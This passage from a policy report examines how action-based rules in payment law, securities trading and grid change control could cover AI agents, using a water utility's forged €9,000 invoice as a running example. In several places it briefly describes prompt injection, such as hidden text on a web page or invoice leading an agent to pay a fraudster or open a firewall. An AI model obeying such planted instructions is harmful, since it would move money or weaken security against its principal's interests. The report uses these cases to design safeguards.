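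The last decision is who answers for a breach. It helps to give each duty to one party. The bank answers if it releases a payment without making a required telephone call, and the utility answers if it opens accounts under other names to keep each total low. The rule can also state that a principal answers for actions taken with its authority, whether a clerk or an agent took them. The utility may then have a contract claim against the agent's provider, but the inspector does not have to wait for them to settle it.

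### Adding up the actions

A drafter can write the trigger as a formula. Let x₁, x₂, …, xₙ be the sizes of all the actions that one principal takes on one surface within a set period, and let T be the threshold. The duty applies when

x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≥ T

If a rule counts messages instead of money, every x equals 1. A limit on single payments uses the same formula, with only one action in the sum.

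Suppose the utility's system makes twelve payments of €900 in one day, a total of €10,800. Whether they trigger a duty depends on what the gatekeeper adds up:

| Threshold | Accounts used | Largest sum the gatekeeper sees | Does the duty apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| €1,000 per payment | One | €900 | No |
| €10,000 a day | One | €10,800 | Yes, at the twelfth payment |
| €10,000 a day for each account | Three, with four payments each | €3,600 | No |
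| €10,000 a day for each principal | Three, with four payments each | €10,800 | Yes, at the twelfth payment |

Adding up the payments for each principal therefore prevents evasion through split payments or multiple accounts, as long as someone can calculate the total. If the three accounts are at three banks, each bank sees only €3,600. The banks could share their totals, but this would reduce their customers' privacy. The law could instead require the utility to keep the total itself, but then no outsider would check the payment before the utility made it.

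How the rule defines the period also matters. If a "day" ends at midnight, the system can make six payments of €900 at 11 p.m. and six more an hour later, and each day's total will be only €5,400. A rolling 24-hour period prevents this. Even then, the threshold limits only the rate of spending. Eleven payments of €900 a day stay under €10,000 but add up to about €3.6 million in a year. A drafter who worries about slow fraud can add a second threshold with a longer period, such as a month.

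A flat total would also be useless for a large company, which may pay out €10,000 before the working day starts. The total should include only actions that carry the risk the rule addresses. For false invoices, those might be payments to suppliers that the principal has never paid before.

The rule must also define "principal", since a company could divide its payments among subsidiaries. Such definitions usually treat companies under common control as one principal. Lawyers will argue about control in borderline cases, but ownership records do not change when a developer rewrites the control program.

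### Verbs instead of nouns

In *You Might Be a Robot*, Casey and Lemley (2020) advise lawmakers to "regulate verbs, not nouns" whenever possible. They doubt that there is a right definition of robots or AI, because the technologies are so varied and change so quickly. They argue that the law needs rules against unsafe driving, not rules that decide whether a car with some autonomous features is a robot (quoted in Schuett, 2019, *Defining the scope of AI regulations*).

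An action-based rule is not always possible. A duty to tell customers that they are talking to a machine has to distinguish machines from people, and describing an action cannot do that. In such situations, Casey and Lemley want courts to decide case by case, using six functional criteria. If a written definition is unavoidable, they would have regulators write it instead of legislators and treat it as temporary.

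Bennett Moses (2007) observes in *Recurring Dilemmas* that technological change often leads to legal problems, though not every technology produces them. That suggests starting from the problem, which in the utility's case is that money goes to an account nobody has checked. This happened long before agents existed. Nicholas Garcia similarly argues, in the closing chapter of the handbook by Cavello and colleagues, that AI can make discrimination, deception or unsafe products more common or harder to detect, but rarely creates such risks. He adds that laws defining AI usually also rely on terms such as "consequential decision" to settle who has a duty, and that those terms might sometimes be enough without the definition. The EU's list of uses strongly supports this last point.

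Schuett supports action-based rules less than the quotation suggests. He tests definitions of AI against six requirements drawn mainly from EU and US law. A definition should not be over-inclusive or under-inclusive, and it should be precise, understandable, practicable and flexible enough to accommodate technical progress. Existing definitions are over-inclusive, under-inclusive and imprecise, and they meet only the flexibility requirement. He considers them too broad and vague but not outdated, since some still fit after decades.

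Schuett's alternative is to define a law's scope by a system's technical approach, application or capabilities, preferably in combination. One of his examples is a rule for "facial recognition systems for law enforcement purposes based on supervised learning". That is narrower than "AI" but still describes a system, and a developer can switch to a method other than supervised learning. Schuett rates the flexibility of technical approaches as unknown. His contrast between a virtual assistant that reminds its user of birthdays and one that can buy products is closer to an action-based rule. But the trigger is still the ability to buy, so the rule would apply before the assistant had bought anything.

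A threshold in euros does well on most of his requirements. Anyone can understand a threshold of €10,000 a day, and a bank can apply it with information it already has. It will always cover some low-risk payments and miss some risky ones, because a payment of €9,999 is about as risky as one of €10,000. It can also go out of date even if software doesn't change. If prices double, the same threshold covers payments worth half as much in real terms, so the statute should let a regulator adjust it.

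### What neutral wording can hide

A rule that names no technology may still assume one. Kaminski (2023), in *Technological "Disruption" of the Law's Imagined Scene*, argues that lawmakers write with a certain setting in mind, and that a change in how people use technology can alter that setting and defeat the rule's purpose. Suppose a rule requires "the customer" to confirm a large payment by entering a code that the bank sends by text message. The rule doesn't mention humans or software, but its drafters pictured a person reading the code. An agent with access to the customer's messages could read and enter the code, and the payment would meet every requirement without anyone looking at it. Casey and Lemley give the real example of US federal vehicle safety standards, which presume that only humans can drive and so could keep machines off the road even once they are the best drivers.

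An action-based rule can survive any rebuilding of the software and still fail when the action no longer passes through an intermediary that can stop it. Garcia argues for neutrality with two historical examples, and the second shows this weakness. Early US telecommunications law was written for voice calls over dedicated circuits, so regulators struggled to classify networks that send data in packets. Early internet copyright law was written for central companies that could monitor material and take it down on request, so it fitted large platforms well and networks of individual users badly. A rule that requires banks to hold payments similarly depends on a bank being involved. Someone who transfers cryptocurrency directly may not use a bank, and Stein notes that financial regulators worry about agents making such transfers partly because there are fewer ways to reverse them.

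In *Rethinking Technology Neutrality*, Greenberg makes the broadest attack on technology-neutral laws. He argues that in the four decades US copyright law has followed this approach, Congress has revised it repeatedly and the law has treated equivalent technologies inconsistently, although lawmakers expect general wording to last longer and to treat old and new technologies equally. He prefers "technological discrimination", meaning statutes that are written for known technologies and are neutral within a particular domain. Courts or agencies would decide whether these statutes extend to new inventions. In his view, such laws can be better tailored and give people more certainty.

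Linford, in *Improving Technology Neutrality Through Compulsory Licensing*, accepts much of this analysis but blames some of the errors on courts that did not apply the neutral approach faithfully. The rules considered here are also worded differently from copyright law, which depends on abstract verbs, such as performing a work "publicly", whose meaning can become uncertain when applied to streaming or cloud storage. "Transferring more than €10,000 from bank accounts in a day" is much less open to argument. A rule like that is specific about the surface and neutral only about who or what acts on it, which is fairly close to Greenberg's proposal. However, lawmakers have to write a separate rule for each surface.

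Another complaint is that neutral rules make people guard against risks that only machines create. A clerk cannot fall for instructions hidden in white text on an invoice, so making her employer test her for it would be pointless. Craig's *Technological Neutrality*, also about copyright, argues that real neutrality means recalibrating rights and interests as circumstances change, not simply extending old rights to new technology. An action-based rule can do this by attaching different duties to the same trigger. For example, a rule could require anyone who pays a new supplier more than €5,000 to check the supplier's account. If software can start the payment, its owner would also have to enforce the spending limit outside the model. Someone still has to tell software from clerks, but if they mistake software for a clerk, only the extra precaution is lost, because the duty to check the account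 applies either way.

*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) argues that forecasts of technology are unreliable and that early legislation has hidden drawbacks, including biased enforcement and regulatory capture, in which the regulated industry comes to control its regulator. It would therefore caution against writing any new rules this early. Action-based rules depend less on forecasts than definitions do, because lawmakers can write them without predicting how developers will build software, but they still require some forecasting. A lawmaker who sets a limit of 10,000 messages a day is guessing what an ordinary business will send in five years.

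### Speed, volume and low cost

Automation can make an old risk much larger without creating a new one. A clerk who needs five minutes for each payment can make twelve in an hour. If each is for €900, all of them are wrong, and nobody notices for an hour, the company loses €10,800. A program that makes one such payment every second would lose €3.24 million in the same time. The loss grows with the rate of payments and the time it takes to stop them, so a precaution that was adequate for the clerk may be far too slow for the program.

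Many institutions also rely on effort, rather than a written rule, to limit how much people use them. Emergency lines can answer everyone partly because calling takes a person's time. Stein warns that agents that can browse or make calls could flood such lines or government websites. He adds that agents may act more alike than people do, because many run on the same few models, and that financial agents withdrawing money at the same time could cause something like a bank run. He describes these structural risks as mostly theoretical so far.

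A threshold can address speed and volume without defining agency. For example, a clerk who types each payment individually will never reach a threshold of 600 payments in an hour. California's SB 1159 uses a similar test, the "volume and frequency" of requests. A high threshold over a short period catches bursts, and a longer period catches slow accumulation.

This method detects automation in general, not just AI agents. A payroll program that pays 1,200 salaries at once would reach the threshold of 600 every month, as would a clerk who uploads a file of those payments. That is tolerable if the rule only requires a log, but a nuisance if the bank must phone someone. Excluding payments to people the company has paid before would exempt most of the payroll while still covering a burst of payments to new recipients.

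Totals for each principal will not detect small actions by many principals that are large when combined. Suppose 10,000 households each have an agent, and one morning each agent moves €5,000 out of the same bank to get a better interest rate. No household reaches a limit of €10,000, but €50 million leaves the bank. To cover such cases, the formula must add up every principal's actions on the surface, and the duty has to fall on the bank, because no household can see what the others are doing.

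### What deployed agents do

Agents rarely take actions that can't be undone, according to the best available measurement. Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its public API and had Claude classify each one. Only 0.8 percent appeared irreversible. About 80 percent of all the calls came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73 percent appeared to involve a human in some way. The 73 percent is an upper estimate, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none.

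The 0.8 percent figure can mislead because the sample consists of individual calls, not whole tasks. A programming agent that edits the same file 60 times counts 60 times. If an invoice agent makes 49 calls to read emails and look up orders for each task, and then one call to pay, only 2 percent of its calls are irreversible, but every task ends in a payment. The study also covers only one company's models, and Anthropic could not always tell real actions from tests.

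Even so, the result is useful for choosing surfaces, because a duty that applies only to irreversible actions would exempt most of an agent's work. But irreversibility alone doesn't justify a duty. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, and one mistaken email hardly needs a law. A message that gives 50,000 people the wrong advice about drinking water might, so the rule also needs a threshold for how many people an action affects.

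Anthropic's data also suggest that autonomy is an unreliable guide to which actions are dangerous. Claude scored groups of similar calls from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk. Cryptocurrency trades made for profit averaged 7.7 for autonomy but 2.2 for risk. Retrieving patients' medical records averaged 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk, and moving containers of reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 2.9 and 4.8. A rule that applied only to highly autonomous actions would cover the trades but not the chemical handling. The scores are a model's rough judgements and are useful mainly for comparison. A few groups scored high on both measures. The riskiest involved hiding code that steals access keys, though Anthropic believes that many of those calls were security tests.

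Stein also rated the stakes of the jobs that agent tools support, using a US survey that asks workers how much their decisions affect other people or their employer's money or reputation. Most tools that act on the outside world support medium-stakes jobs such as administering computer systems. Finance is the clear exception, with more of these tools in high-stakes jobs than the general pattern predicts. In medicine, he found tools that process images but none that authorise prescriptions, though private tools may go further. On this evidence, rules could sensibly start with payments and live computer systems, and a rule about prescriptions can wait a little.

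The most important trend for rule design is the growth of general-purpose tools, such as those that control a web browser or run any code. Their share of downloads rose from 41 to 50 percent over the study's 16 months, and 94 percent of downloads of general-purpose servers included the ability to act. Stein points out that the risks of a tool for transferring cryptocurrency are clear, whereas a browser can fetch a necessary file or a piece of malware. A law that listed dangerous tools would therefore have to include the browser, and would then cover nearly everything. A duty on the bank avoids this problem. The bank receives an instruction to pay €9,000, and its duty can be the same whether the agent used a dedicated payment tool or clicked buttons on the bank's website.

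### Three invented rules and the four builds

Suppose a legislature adopted one rule for each of the utility's tasks. A bank must hold a payment and telephone the supplier once a principal's payments to new suppliers reach €5,000 in 24 hours. A utility must have a second engineer test any firewall change that admits outside connections. A phone carrier must delay a principal's messages for an hour once they reach 10,000 in a day. Assume the firewall change in the example admits outside connections.

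| Rule | Build A: model in a loop | Build B: fixed program | Build C: chain of narrow programs | Build D: loop with approval clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payments to new suppliers | Covered | Covered | Covered if the bank knows who the principal is | Covered |
| Firewall changes | Covered | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Mass messages | Covered | Covered | Covered if the carrier adds up the firms' accounts | Covered |

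Only Build C causes problems. The firm that releases payments might hold its clients' money in its own account, in which case the bank would treat the firm as its customer and could not tell which suppliers are new to the utility. If the utility divided its list among six messaging firms, each would send about 8,300 messages and stay below the threshold. The law can require these firms to pass on the principal's name with each action. These problems come from how the businesses are arranged, and would arise just as easily if all the firms employed clerks instead of using AI agents.

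Build A is more exposed to prompt injection, and an action-based rule makes no special provision for that. But if a forged invoice tricks the model into opening the firewall, the firewall rule applies to that change.

In build D, the clerk's click does not affect any of the three triggers, but it could affect whether the duty is met. If the payment rule said only that "the principal must confirm", a careless click might satisfy it. A click cannot satisfy a duty to telephone the supplier on a number that does not come from the invoice.

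## Payments and securities trading

Banks and brokers already act as gatekeepers for most large movements of money, under rules that mostly predate AI agents. Many of these rules cover agents as written. The main difficulty is in payment law. A refund can depend on what the customer authorised, but the bank usually cannot see what she told her agent to do.

### From instruction to settlement

The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *The Next AI Frontier* (2025) gives the example of a traveller who tells an AI agent to book a trip to Miami for under $700. Suppose she lives in the US, the agent has the login to her bank account, and it spends $1,100. Her payment goes through six stages:

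1. Instruction: she states the task and the limit, and gives the agent a way to pay. Payment law does not require her to record the limit anywhere.
2. Order: the agent accepts the hotel's terms. Under the E-SIGN Act, nobody can reject the contract solely because software formed it.
3. Authentication: her bank checks that the instruction comes from someone entitled to use the account. EU law is at its strictest here.
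4. Screening: the bank checks the balance, its own limits and signs of fraud, and may refuse or hold the payment.
5. Settlement: the money moves from her bank to the hotel's bank.
6. Dispute: she asks for her money back, and the law determines who bears the loss.

The bank can still stop the payment at the third and fourth stages, but at that point it has only a valid login and an instruction to pay $1,100. It learns about the $700 limit at the sixth stage, if at all.

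Some blockchain networks settle transfers in seconds and cannot reverse them. Tarbert (2026), in *Dollar Statecraft in the Internet Financial System*, distinguishes this technical finality from legal finality, because commercial and insolvency law still determine who bears a loss. The traveller therefore has a claim against someone, but she may have to sue to recover the money.

### Regulation E and the borrowed card

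In the US, Regulation E governs electronic transfers from consumers' accounts. The regulation, published in the eCFR, the government's online code of regulations, defines an "unauthorized electronic fund transfer" as one initiated by someone other than the consumer, without actual authority, and from which the consumer receives no benefit. It limits what consumers can lose from such transfers. For example, a consumer who reports a stolen card within two business days of learning of the theft loses at most $50.

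The definition excludes transfers by anyone to whom the consumer "furnished" an access device, unless she has told the bank that this person's transfers are no longer authorised. The CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, describes an access device as a "card, code, or other means of access" to the account. The official commentary on the regulation applies the exclusion to a family member or co-worker who exceeds the authority the consumer gave, so the consumer is fully liable for those transfers until she notifies the bank.

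This is reasonable if she lends her debit card to her brother, because she chose him and can judge whether he is reliable, while the bank does not know what the two of them agreed. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) concludes that the same presumption applies to AI agents, even when an agent goes beyond what the consumer intended, so the traveller would bear the loss.

The comparison with a brother works badly for software. Regulation E defines a "person" as a human being or an organisation, and an agent is neither. If the agent is the traveller's tool, she initiated the transfer, so it was not unauthorised. If the company that runs the agent initiated it, she furnished that company with her login, and the exclusion applies. She loses either way, although she had much less chance to judge the software than to judge her brother. She can notify the bank afterwards, but by then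 the agent may have made dozens of payments.

Prompt injection is harder to classify. Suppose a fraudster hides instructions on a hotel's web page, and a traveller's agent follows them and sends him $1,100. The CFPB's *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* explain that when a fraudster tricks a consumer into sharing her login, she has not "furnished" it and is still protected. But the traveller gave her login to the agent willingly, and the fraudster manipulated the agent without obtaining the login. A court could treat this as fraud on the consumer or as a mistake by someone she trusted, and the regulation does not settle which.

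The Center for Data Innovation's *Agentic commerce is coming* (2026) argues that Regulation E provides no clear framework for disputes about agents. That is true of disputes over prompt injection. For simple overspending, the regulation is fairly clear, but the result is harsh.

Credit cards give the traveller a little more protection. Goodwin explains that a card payment counts as authorised if whoever initiated it had actual, implied or apparent authority, which arguably covers an agent that exceeded its instructions. But the traveller can dispute charges for goods or services that she did not accept or that the merchant did not deliver as agreed. The card networks also voluntarily promise that customers will pay nothing for unauthorised transactions, but this does not help her if the agent's purchase counts as authorised.

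She could also sue the agent's provider. Baker McKenzie notes that under a recent California law, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI system may not argue that the system caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability, and few people would sue over $400.

Regulation E's scope is durable because it covers electronic transfers from consumers' accounts, whatever software sends the instruction. Its rule on who bears the loss is less durable because it assumes that anyone who borrows a card is a person the cardholder knows.

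### Strong customer authentication

To prevent unauthorised payments, the EU's second Payment Services Directive (PSD2) requires banks to check a customer's identity through strong customer authentication before an electronic payment goes through, unless an exemption applies. The customer must supply at least two of three kinds of evidence: something she knows, such as a password; something she has, such as her phone; and something she is, such as a fingerprint. For an online payment, she must also see the amount and the payee, and the authentication code works only for that amount and payee.

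This protects a customer well if she looks at her phone. Whether an agent, a simple script or her brother fills in the hotel's form, she sees "€1,100" before the money leaves and can refuse. If she lets the agent read and enter her codes, she loses this protection, and a bank could argue that she failed to keep her credentials safe and should bear the whole loss.

Some exemptions let an agent pay without asking the customer each time. Banks may skip authentication for online payments of up to €30, until the customer has made five in a row or spent €100. They may also skip it for payees on a list the customer has approved and for repeated payments of the same amount to the same payee. An agent could reorder groceries within these limits but could not make most travel bookings.

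She could also authenticate once, when she signs a mandate that lets a merchant collect later payments. If the mandate does not state the exact amount and the merchant takes more than she could reasonably have expected, PSD2 lets her claim a refund within eight weeks. Payment law needs a similar test for an agent that exceeds its instructions. However, this refund right covers only payments initiated by or through the payee, so it would not help when her own agent instructs the bank.

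The EU is replacing much of PSD2 with a Payment Services Regulation, which the European Commission proposed in June 2023. The Parliament and the Council reached a provisional agreement in November 2025, and HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026) still described it as provisional in July 2026. The regulation will have a transition period after adoption, so PSD2's authentication rules still apply. The Commission's proposal kept strong customer authentication but would let both pieces of evidence come from the same category, provided they are independent. This change would help customers without smartphones, but it does not settle when software may confirm a payment for its owner.

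Britain inherited the EU's detailed authentication rules, but HM Treasury has committed to revoking them so that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms, can write rules about outcomes instead. The Treasury acknowledges that the existing rules reduced fraud but says they caused "burdensome frictions" for customers. In its consultation, it also notes that Britain's payment regulations predate AI and asks whether the provisions on authentication, consent and liability need updating for agents.

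One recent British reform suits payments made by AI agents, although it does not mention them. Payment firms may now delay certain payments by up to 72 hours if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that a fraudster has deceived the customer into paying and they need time to contact the customer. The delay is useful whether the customer or an agent sent the payment. The rules would still need to make clear that firms can also delay a payment when the fraudster deceived only the agent.

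### Proof of what the customer authorised

In October 2026, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer announced its plan for regulating AI agents in a speech at a Bloomberg event (Rusu, *Building the future of finance in the age of AI*, 2026). The planned framework will cover agent identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution, according to the payments news site PYMNTS (*UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance*, 2026). In March, the FCA had said only that it would consider whether agentic payments needed new regulation, according to Payment Expert (2026).

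In November the FCA published *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), which sets out its expectations of financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Albu (2026) explains in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* that whether a company needs authorisation depends on what its agent does. Payment services, credit broking and financial advice may all require authorisation, even if the company calls itself a technology provider. Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026) adds that an application that initially only displays financial information may need authorisation once it gains new functions. This action-based approach deals with an agent that acquires a payment tool after launch much better than a definition of an agent would.

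The FCA's expectations are less settled on delegated authority. Albu reports that firms should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. They should also consider whether to accept payments instructed by agents at all. According to separate guidance, consumers can approve each transaction or let an agent operate within limits they set beforehand. Limits are more practical for anyone who uses an agent often, provided something outside the agent enforces them.

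The US Congress has discussed the same problem but has not legislated. On 2 September 2026 the House Financial Services Committee held a hearing on economic growth, with witnesses from banking, the New York Stock Exchange and the stablecoin company Circle, according to its staff memo, *Strengthening the American Economy* (2026). A stablecoin is a digital token designed to hold the value of a currency such as the dollar. Heath Tarbert, Circle's president, discussed AI agents in only one paragraph of his long written testimony. He described payment systems in which agents act within mandates and spending limits that people set, and said that legal identity and human accountability should remain. Circle has built payment infrastructure for agents, so it has a commercial interest in the adoption of such systems.

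PYMNTS's *Lawmakers Test the Rules for AI Agents That Move Money* reports that Representative Bryan Steil then asked whether smart contracts, programs that release money automatically when a condition is met, needed more work before agents use them with stablecoins. Tarbert agreed that they did. Representative Bill Foster argued that a legally traceable person must stand behind every agent in finance.

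Knowing who that person is does not settle whether she approved a particular payment. Foster had raised this problem at an earlier hearing in June, when he asked what happens if a payment goes wrong because an agent did something unauthorised (Office of Rep. Bill Foster, *AI agents raise new questions around liability and consumer protection*, 2026). Paige Pidano Paridon of the Bank Policy Institute, which represents large banks, said Congress and regulators should consider the question carefully, but she did not answer it.

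In November, a panel at the annual conference of The Clearing House, a payments company owned by large banks, discussed who should pay when an AI agent exceeds a shopper's instructions. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers' Instructions* (2026) reports that panellists also discussed how a bank could verify what a shopper had delegated, since it may see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. An enforcement attorney from New York argued that AI providers should bear the loss when their software exceeds its instructions. That would put the loss on the party best able to fix the software, but someone would still have to prove what the instructions were, and the provider would often hold the only record.

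The simplest remedy is for the customer to give her limit to the bank as well as to the agent. If the bank has recorded "up to $700, travel companies only, until Friday", it can refuse the $1,100 payment, which avoids a later dispute about the prompt. This works for limits on amounts, payees and dates, but not for an instruction such as "somewhere quiet", so disputes about quality would still need a refund rule.

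### The market access rule and Knight Capital

US securities law solved a similar problem by making the broker check each order before it reaches an exchange. Some brokers had let customers send orders directly to exchanges under the broker's name, bypassing the broker's controls. Traders called this "naked access". In November 2010 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) ended it with Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule.

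The rule requires a broker with access to an exchange to have controls that automatically block any order that would take a customer or the broker past a preset credit or capital limit, or that looks mistaken because of its price, its size or its resemblance to earlier orders. With narrow exceptions, the broker must keep these controls under its direct and exclusive control. Its chief executive must certify each year that the controls comply with the rule.

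Fast automated trading was the main reason for the rule, but its duties depend on access to the market, not on a definition of an algorithm. An order faces the same checks whether a person typed it, a fixed program generated it or a language model chose it. Brokers set their own limits, so a small broker's can be very different from a large bank's. The limits must be "reasonably designed" to control the risk, which leaves room for argument about what is reasonable.

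On 1 August 2012, with the rule already in force, the broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. According to the SEC's order against the firm, a technician had installed new trading code on seven of eight servers but missed the eighth. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on an old function, which was still on the eighth server. That function no longer detected when an order was complete, so it kept sending more orders. While handling 212 customer orders, the system made over 4 million trades in 154 stocks.

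Before the market opened, Knight's systems sent staff 97 emails that mentioned an error, but nobody acted on them. During the incident, staff made the problem worse by removing the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly.

The SEC fined Knight $12 million in October 2013, in its first case under the market access rule. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected it to any control that could stop orders. The firm ended up with positions worth billions. The SEC could punish Knight without deciding how autonomous the system was or who had designed its steps. A rule for AI agents would not have covered Knight, because the program followed fixed instructions and contained no AI model.

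The Knight case also shows the limits of action-based rules. The rule required the right precaution, but the firm did not take it, and the SEC acted only after the loss. The fine was less than 3 percent of the loss, so it probably added little to Knight's existing reasons to be careful. An inspection that tested whether the $2 million limit worked might have prevented the loss.

### Regulation AT

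In 2015 the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, proposed Regulation AT, which defined algorithmic trading and the firms that do it. The definition covered trading in which a computer decides whether to place, change or cancel an order, or determines details such as its timing, price or quantity. It excluded orders for which a person had entered every detail by hand. The firms covered, called "AT Persons", would have had to test and monitor their systems, and some would have had to register with the CFTC for the first time.

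Firms objected that the definition was too broad, since ordinary software for carrying out a trader's order often chooses when to execute the order or splits it into parts. They objected even more strongly to a requirement to keep their source code available to officials without a subpoena. Firms regard that code as their most valuable secret, and they doubted that the government could keep it safe.

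The CFTC revised the proposal in 2016. It limited the category of AT Persons to firms that traded an average of at least 20,000 contracts a day over six months, and required the Commission's approval before staff could obtain source code. The CFTC used trading volume, as an action-based rule would, to narrow a definition that covered too many systems.

The CFTC withdrew the revised proposal in June 2020, when Tarbert was chairman, and adopted three general principles that December. Exchanges must have rules to prevent and reduce disruptions from electronic trading, apply pre-trade risk controls to all electronic orders, and report significant disruptions to the CFTC. These principles do not require anyone to decide whether a trader is algorithmic. Critics within the CFTC objected that the principles mostly described what exchanges already did. If so, they are easy to keep up to date partly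 because they require little that is new.

### MiFID II

The EU's experience is evidence on the other side. Its financial markets directive, MiFID II, which took effect in January 2018, defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order, such as timing, price or quantity, with limited or no human intervention. Firms that trade this way must notify their regulators, test their systems, set limits on orders and be able to cancel all outstanding orders at once. The EU's markets authority reviewed the regime in 2021 and found no fundamental problems.

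The definition has lasted partly because it is broad and names no technique. It covers a language model that picks shares as well as a formula from 2010. A supporting regulation also counts human intervention as limited if an automated system makes decisions at any stage of initiating, generating, routing or executing an order. A system would therefore probably still meet the definition if a trader clicked to approve each order. MiFID II also has a narrower category for high-frequency trading, with a test that counts actions. Firms can enter this category by sending an average of two messages a second about one financial instrument.

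Still, unlike the market access rule, the definition excludes systems that only route orders to trading venues without determining any other parameter. Knight's faulty router would probably have met the definition because it also split customers' orders into smaller ones, but a plain router that sent the same order thousands of times might not. Under the market access rule, the broker must block duplicate orders from either kind of router.

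MiFID II also requires trading venues to reject orders that exceed preset price and volume limits or are clearly mistaken, whoever sends them. These checks apply even to orders from a system that falls outside the directive's definition of algorithmic trading.

A case from London shows why a hard limit on order size is useful. In May 2022 a Citigroup trader meant to sell $58 million of shares but typed a number in the wrong field and created an order for $444 billion. The firm's controls blocked $255 billion of it. The rest went to an algorithm designed to sell in portions through the day, which sold $1.4 billion before the trader cancelled the order. He had dismissed a pop-up that contained 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 lines. In 2024 British regulators fined the firm about £62 million for failures in its controls. Because a person made and approved the error and an algorithm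 carried it out, a limit on the size of any order mattered more than how anyone classified the system.

### What the three trading rules can show

The three rules come closest to a natural experiment comparing definition-based and action-based regulation, because each addressed the danger that software could send harmful orders faster than people could stop them. The market access rule has covered new kinds of trading software without needing a new definition. Regulation AT was disputed for almost five years and never took effect. MiFID II defined the activity and is still in force.

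The comparison does not establish that Regulation AT failed because of its definition. The proposal also included requirements for source code and new registrations, and control of the CFTC passed from Democrats to Republicans in 2017. With the same definition but lighter duties, it might have passed. The survival of the market access rule also does not show that it prevents losses. Nobody knows how many mistaken orders it has stopped, and at least one firm, Knight, ignored it and lost an enormous amount of money.

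MiFID II also shows that a definition of software can last, but its definition works in favourable conditions: the firms already need licences, trading has a narrow set of measurable parameters, and venues check every order anyway. None of these conditions holds for AI agents in general, although the last partly holds for an agent that pays invoices, because a bank can check its payments.

### The €9,000 invoice in the four builds

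Suppose the water utility is in the euro area and its €9,000 invoice from a new supplier is a forgery. EU authentication rules cover business payments. Since October 2025, banks in the euro area have also had to check whether the payee's name matches the account number before a customer, including a business, authorises a transfer in euros. In the United States, Regulation E would not protect the utility, because it covers only consumers.

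| Rule | Build A: model in a loop | Build B: fixed program | Build C: chain of narrow programs | Build D: loop with approval clicks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation E | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| EU strong customer authentication | Covered, unless exempt | Covered, unless exempt | Covered, unless exempt | Covered, unless exempt |
| EU check of the payee's name | Covered | Covered, unless the utility opts out for batches | Covered, unless the payer opts out for batches | Covered |

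None of these results depends on whether the utility's software is an AI agent. Payment channels that only businesses can use are exempt from authentication if regulators are satisfied that they are at least as secure. Many companies pay their suppliers through such channels, so the bank might not ask anyone at the utility to confirm the payment in any of the builds.

Even without the exemption, authentication would not reveal the forgery, because it establishes only that the utility sent the instruction, which it did. In build D, the clerk's click in the utility's software does not count as authentication unless it includes the bank's own step. If she completes that step, she sees "€9,000" and the supplier's name, which match the forged invoice.

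The name check is more useful. If a fraudster copies a real company's invoice and changes only the account number, the bank will report that the name and number do not match. The check will not stop a payment to an account opened in the name of an invented supplier, because the name and number will match. Businesses can opt out of the check when they submit many payments together. Builds B and C are more likely to pay in batches, so they may lose this protection, as would a clerk who uploads a file of payments.

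The builds differ most in what happens after a warning. Under the EU rule, the bank must report a mismatch, but the payer may go ahead anyway and then generally bears the loss. In build A, the warning becomes another piece of text in the model's prompt, and the forged invoice may already contain a sentence explaining why the names differ. The program in build B can stop if its programmers included that step. The warning helps in build C only if the firm that releases payments passes it back to the utility, and in build D only if the clerk reads it. Requiring the bank to telephone new suppliers before paying them would protect all four builds equally, because it does not rely on anyone at the utility heeding the warning.

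## Changes to infrastructure and live computer systems

The law can order a bank to hold a company's payment to a supplier, but usually nobody outside a water utility can stop a change to its firewall. The law can instead require the utility itself to follow a procedure called change control. Engineers used change control long before AI agents existed, and it works the same way whoever or whatever makes the change.

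### How change control works

Suppose the company that made the utility's pumps wants to read their sensors from its own offices. An engineer has to open a port, a numbered entrance, in the utility's firewall. Under change control, the work goes like this:

1. The utility keeps a record of the firewall's normal settings, called the baseline.
2. The engineer writes down the change she wants, and someone with authority approves it.
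3. She tries it on a copy of the firewall that has no connection to the pumps.
4. She changes the live firewall, and a log records what changed, when and from whose account.
5. She checks that the firewall still blocks everything else. If it doesn't, she restores the old settings.

The steps depend on each other. Settings that nobody recorded cannot be restored, and an inspector cannot pick out an unauthorised change without a list of the authorised ones. At Knight Capital, the fifth step, comparing the eight servers after the installation, would have revealed the one that the technician missed.

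### The North American grid standards

In the United States, change control is a legal duty for the most important parts of the electricity grid. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) approves reliability standards written by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), and either body can enforce them. A violation can cost a company more than $1 million a day. NERC's Critical Infrastructure Protection (CIP) standards deal mainly with cybersecurity, and one of them, CIP-010, covers changes.

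Whether CIP-010 applies depends on the importance of the equipment and the kind of change. Another standard, CIP-002, sorts computer systems into high, medium and low impact by how much harm their failure or misuse could do to the grid. Companies with only low-impact systems are exempt from CIP-010. About 1,673 US organisations must comply with the CIP standards, according to FERC's *Virtualization Reliability Standards* (2026). FERC expected only about 400 of them to have more paperwork under the latest versions of CIP-010 and nine related standards.

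Changing a particular firewall setting, for example, triggers the same duties whether a technician, a contractor's script or an AI agent does it.

NERC's *CIP-010-5*, the newest version of the standard, sets stricter duties for systems with a higher impact level. Companies must authorise changes to medium- and high-impact systems and verify afterwards that the security controls still work. For high-impact systems only, they must also test changes beforehand and check for unauthorised changes at least every 35 days. Companies must keep their evidence for three years. The standard mentions reversal only as one example of how a company can show that it dealt with a change that went wrong, and does not require every change to be reversible.

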